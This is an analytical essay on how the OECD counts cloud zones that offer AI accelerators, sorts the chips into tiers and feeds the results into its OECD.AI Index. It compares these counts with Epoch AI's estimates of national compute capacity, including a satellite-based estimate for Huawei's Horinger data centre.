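The OECD now collects the data on its OECD.AI site with software that queries each cloud provider's application programming interface (API), which customers' programs use to look up and order computing. It previously depended on researchers reading the providers' websites. Some providers require an account to query the API, but the OECD uses only access available to ordinary customers.

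The software first retrieves a provider's regions and availability zones, then the "instances" offered in each zone. An instance is a rentable machine with a set amount of memory, a specific processor and sometimes a specific accelerator. The software uses these specifications to work out which accelerators each zone offers. The OECD repeats the process on a regular schedule, whereas the two earlier counts each covered a single point in time.

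A zone is the smallest location that a provider's API shows. Zones give more detail than regions, but the providers still define the zone boundaries.

As of April 2026, the data covered seven providers: Google, Microsoft, AWS, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. The OECD planned to add more, such as Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave (an American company that specialises in renting out GPUs).

### Four tiers of chip

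The OECD sorts every chip that the queries find into one of four tiers, using the chips' documented capabilities and advice from experts.

| Tier | Suitable for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300; AMD MI300X; Google TPU v5p; AWS Trainium2 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | Nvidia T4; AWS Inferentia2 |
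| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia P100 and M60 |

Each zone takes the tier of its best chip, as each country took the class of its best chip in the pilot. Zones without GPUs form a fifth category.

The list includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which fixes the pilot's most serious omission. It also includes the Nvidia A800, the export version for China, which the pilot did not find in any region. Either a provider has started renting out A800s since 2023, or the automated search found A800s that the manual search missed.

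Some of the classifications are doubtful. The TPU v3 appears in both Tier 1 and Tier 2, so a zone whose best chip is the TPU v3 could go in either. One of the two entries may be a mistake for the TPU v4, which is missing from the list. Tier 4, for chips "not capable of AI workloads", includes Nvidia's P4 and P40. These chips are obsolete but can run AI models, and Nvidia launched them in 2016 specifically for inference.

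These oddities probably affect few zones. The breadth of Tier 1 matters more. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a report for the research group Epoch AI (Cottier and Bye, 2026), rates Nvidia's B300 at about 2.5 times an H100. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's peak speed, so one B300 is worth about eight A100s, yet the OECD treats the two chips alike.

Tier 1 also includes Nvidia's L40S, which lacks the company's fast direct link between chips. The OECD's tiers do not record networking, but the links between chips can matter as much as the chips themselves when training a large model, because the work is split among many chips that constantly exchange data. *GPU Clusters*, Epoch AI's database of large computing facilities by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, notes that some clusters lack the networking for the most demanding AI work.

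The tiers will also become outdated. The A100 is still in the top tier, although it is now as old as the V100 was when the pilot's researchers judged the V100 too weak for training advanced models. If the OECD keeps the current threshold, almost every country will eventually look well equipped as old chips spread, but raising it will move some countries down a tier without their losing any chips.

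### Why the new data do not continue the old series

The OECD advises caution when comparing versions of its data. The unit, the providers and the chip classes all changed between the nine-provider count and the 2026 data, and any of these changes could move a country up or down.

Changing the unit from regions to zones makes a large difference by itself, because Chinese regions contain more zones on average than American ones. Comparing a 2023 count of regions with a 2026 count of zones would show China's lead growing even if neither country had built anything.

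Six of the nine earlier providers remain, Baidu has been added, and Huawei, Hetzner and OVHcloud are missing. A country whose only accelerators belong to one of those three would now appear to have none. Leaving out Huawei is a particular problem for China's count, because Huawei is both a large cloud provider and the country's biggest developer of AI chips. Hetzner and OVHcloud were two of the three European companies in the earlier count.

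The longer list of chips has the opposite effect. The pilot ignored the T4, so a country whose best chip was the T4 scored zero in 2023 but would now have Tier 3 zones. A region with only TPUs would have gone from uncounted to Tier 1.

In September 2026, the OECD still described the method on its website's overview page as counting cloud regions, although the notes to the data described it as counting zones. Anyone who cites a figure from the site should check whether it counts regions or zones.

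With automation, the OECD can avoid such breaks in future. When it adds Huawei, for example, it could publish the first updated totals both with and without Huawei, so that readers can separate real growth from wider coverage. This method can't repair the break between 2023 and 2026, because nobody ran the new queries in 2023.

### What the published share means

The OECD publishes the share of each country's zones that fall in each tier. It divides the number of zones in the tier by the total number of zones in the country:

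share in a tier = zones in that tier ÷ all zones in the country

Suppose Country A has two zones, both in Tier 1, while Country B has 80 zones, 40 of them in Tier 1. Country A's share is 2 ÷ 2, or 100%, and Country B's is 40 ÷ 80, or 50%. Country B therefore gets half Country A's score, although it has twenty times as many Tier 1 zones.

The share still indicates how far top-tier chips have spread through a country's commercial cloud, and so how likely a customer who already uses a local zone is to find them there. The raw count is a better guide to how many zones a customer can choose from and whether there is an alternative if one fails. Neither figure gives the number of chips, so Country A's two zones could hold more than Country B's forty.

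The share can also fall when a country gains a cloud zone. If a provider opened a third zone in Country A for ordinary web hosting, with no accelerators, Country A's share would drop from 100% to 67%, even though its businesses would have lost nothing.

The pilot's figures show how this would work for real countries, if regions stand in for zones and A100s for the top tier. Israel's only region offered A100s, so Israel would score 100%. The United States offered them in 18 of its 27 regions and Ireland in two of three, so both would score 67%. China would score 25% and India 11%. India's score is an improvement on the pilot's own rule, which put the country in the same class as the United States, but the scores for Israel and Ireland are clearly misleading as measures of national capacity.

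The share is undefined for a country with no zones, because the formula would divide zero by zero. In the pilot, 16 OECD members had no zones. A wider list of providers may reduce that number, but anyone scoring all the members has to decide how to treat those that still have none.

### The OECD.AI Index

*The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026), a technical paper released on 19 February 2026, sets out a composite measure that scores OECD members on AI using 28 indicators. The measure is meant to assess how well governments are carrying out the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles that its members first adopted in 2019.

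The Index has five components, which match the five policy areas that the OECD lists in the Recommendation:

1. investing in AI research and development;
2. fostering an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI;
3. shaping the governance and policy environment;
4. building people's skills and preparing for changes in the labour market;
5. international co-operation.

Each component has sub-components, each with one or more indicators. An expert group met eight times over two years to advise on the design. The OECD says the Index is not a ranking and does not measure a country's overall readiness for AI. For now it covers only OECD members, which leaves out China, India and nearly all the countries with no accelerators in the earlier counts. The OECD wants to extend it to other governments that have endorsed the principles.

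Lehdonvirta and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their work would contribute data to the Index. Compute presumably belongs in the second component, since the matching OECD principle includes computing infrastructure in the ecosystem governments should foster. The technical paper describes how the OECD fills in missing values, normalises indicators and weights them. But the Index's main web page does not specify which compute figure the OECD uses or how it rescales and weights that figure, so readers cannot tell from the page how much a country's cloud zones affect its score.

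The weight of compute in the index may well be small. If all 28 indicators counted equally, one compute indicator would make up 3.6% of the total. If the five components counted equally and compute were one of four equally weighted indicators in its component, it would make up 5%. These percentages are illustrations, not the OECD's actual weights.

The choice of figure could matter more. A common way to normalise an indicator is to give the lowest country 0 and the highest 1, and to place the others in between:

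score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If a third country with zones but none in Tier 1 were added to the two earlier hypothetical countries, Country A would score 1 and Country B 0.5 using shares. Using the number of Tier 1 zones instead would reverse their order, with Country B scoring 1 and Country A only 0.05.

Countries without zones are also difficult to score. If the OECD treated them as having a share of zero, they would tie with countries that have plenty of zones but no good chips. If it treated their shares as missing and estimated them from other data, they could score higher than those countries, which would be hard to defend.

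The OECD updates the Index every year and warns that the indicators and data behind it may change, so year-to-year movements need careful interpretation. For example, adding Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave to the cloud data could change members' scores even if their actual cloud compute stayed the same.

### Counting locations against estimating capacity

Other researchers have tried to estimate the amount of compute in each country, which the OECD leaves out. Epoch AI has done the most work on this, using several methods.

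Epoch AI's GPU Clusters database lists more than 500 large facilities. Pilz and colleagues searched for them in news articles, company announcements, research papers, existing lists of supercomputers and GPU rental marketplaces. They then looked up the number and type of chips at each facility by hand and multiplied the number by the performance per chip. By this measure, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares.

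A second method starts from trade data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page summarises an October 2026 analysis of customs records and Chinese domestic production. The analysis estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

These shares look very different from those in the nine-provider count:

| | Accelerator regions, end of 2024 | Cluster performance, May 2025 | AI compute added since 2022 |
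|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% | about 75% | 72% |
| China | 17% | 15% | about 10% |
| All other economies | 64% | about 10% | about 18% |

Economies other than the United States and China had almost two-thirds of the places where customers could rent accelerators, but perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the computing power. This strongly supports the view of some informants in the pilot study that American regions held more chips.

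Epoch AI's figures also cover private clusters, which the OECD deliberately leaves out, and many of the largest are in the United States. The gap between the two sources therefore does not show that the average American cloud region is many times larger than a foreign one. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta is not among the cloud providers the OECD counts, and the other four use some of their chips for their own products. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much compute is for rent in each country, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from bigger cloud sites and how much from private ones.

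The capacity estimates also have serious gaps. Pilz and colleagues think their database covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025. They believe the distribution is still broadly representative, but facilities that nobody writes about are hard to find. In the public data, they anonymise Chinese facilities and round those facilities' figures to one significant digit. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

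Customs records do not depend on companies' announcements, so it is reassuring that they also put the United States' share at around three-quarters. But smuggling makes them less reliable. In 2024–25, China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to that of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China, so an error in the smuggling estimate could noticeably change China's share.

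Even an accurate count of chips would not measure a country's computing power. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news site's article on the customs analysis, 何 (2026) reported that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. 何 wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, but the 10% figure matches Epoch AI's own.

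### One data centre in Inner Mongolia

Cottier and Bye's study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of how the quantity of compute at a single site can be measured. The campus is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Huawei does not publish the number of chips there, so the researchers worked it out from the cooling equipment.

AI chips produce a lot of heat. The researchers bought high-resolution satellite images, identified the cooling units on and around each building, and estimated how much heat they could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI hardware, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that three of the four were running.

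The images cannot show which chips are inside, so the researchers used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips took four months to go from sale to use. They also allowed for partly empty buildings, using Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry, which applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76%. They estimated a total of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

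This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would put Horinger at roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if the estimate for Colossus 2 is right. Errors in these estimates are far too small to explain the gap.

The OECD's data should include neither site, because Huawei and SpaceX are not among the seven providers it covers. Even if the OECD added both companies, its data would not show the difference in size between the sites. If each site were a single zone with Tier 1 chips, the OECD would count one zone for China and one for the United States.

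Growth would be just as hard to see. Horinger had about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. A zone that quadrupled its capacity in this way would look the same throughout if it already offered the chip it was adding. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

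Planned projects could change countries' positions even more abruptly. Epoch AI's cluster database lists a planned 5-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates, where the pilot found none of the five chips it covered. A second phase in 2030 could provide 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this figure very rough because it is based on the announced power supply and the expected date, and such projects are often scaled back or delayed. But even a fraction of that amount would greatly increase the country's capacity while adding perhaps a few zones to the OECD's count.

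The OECD intends to supplement its data with estimates of energy use and data centre capacity. Horinger suggests that this is feasible for large sites, though expensive and imprecise. It would be harder for a small cloud zone that shares a building with other customers' servers, because the rooftop cooling units are little help in estimating how many GPUs are inside. The OECD would also still need the providers' listings to determine whether outsiders may rent the chips.
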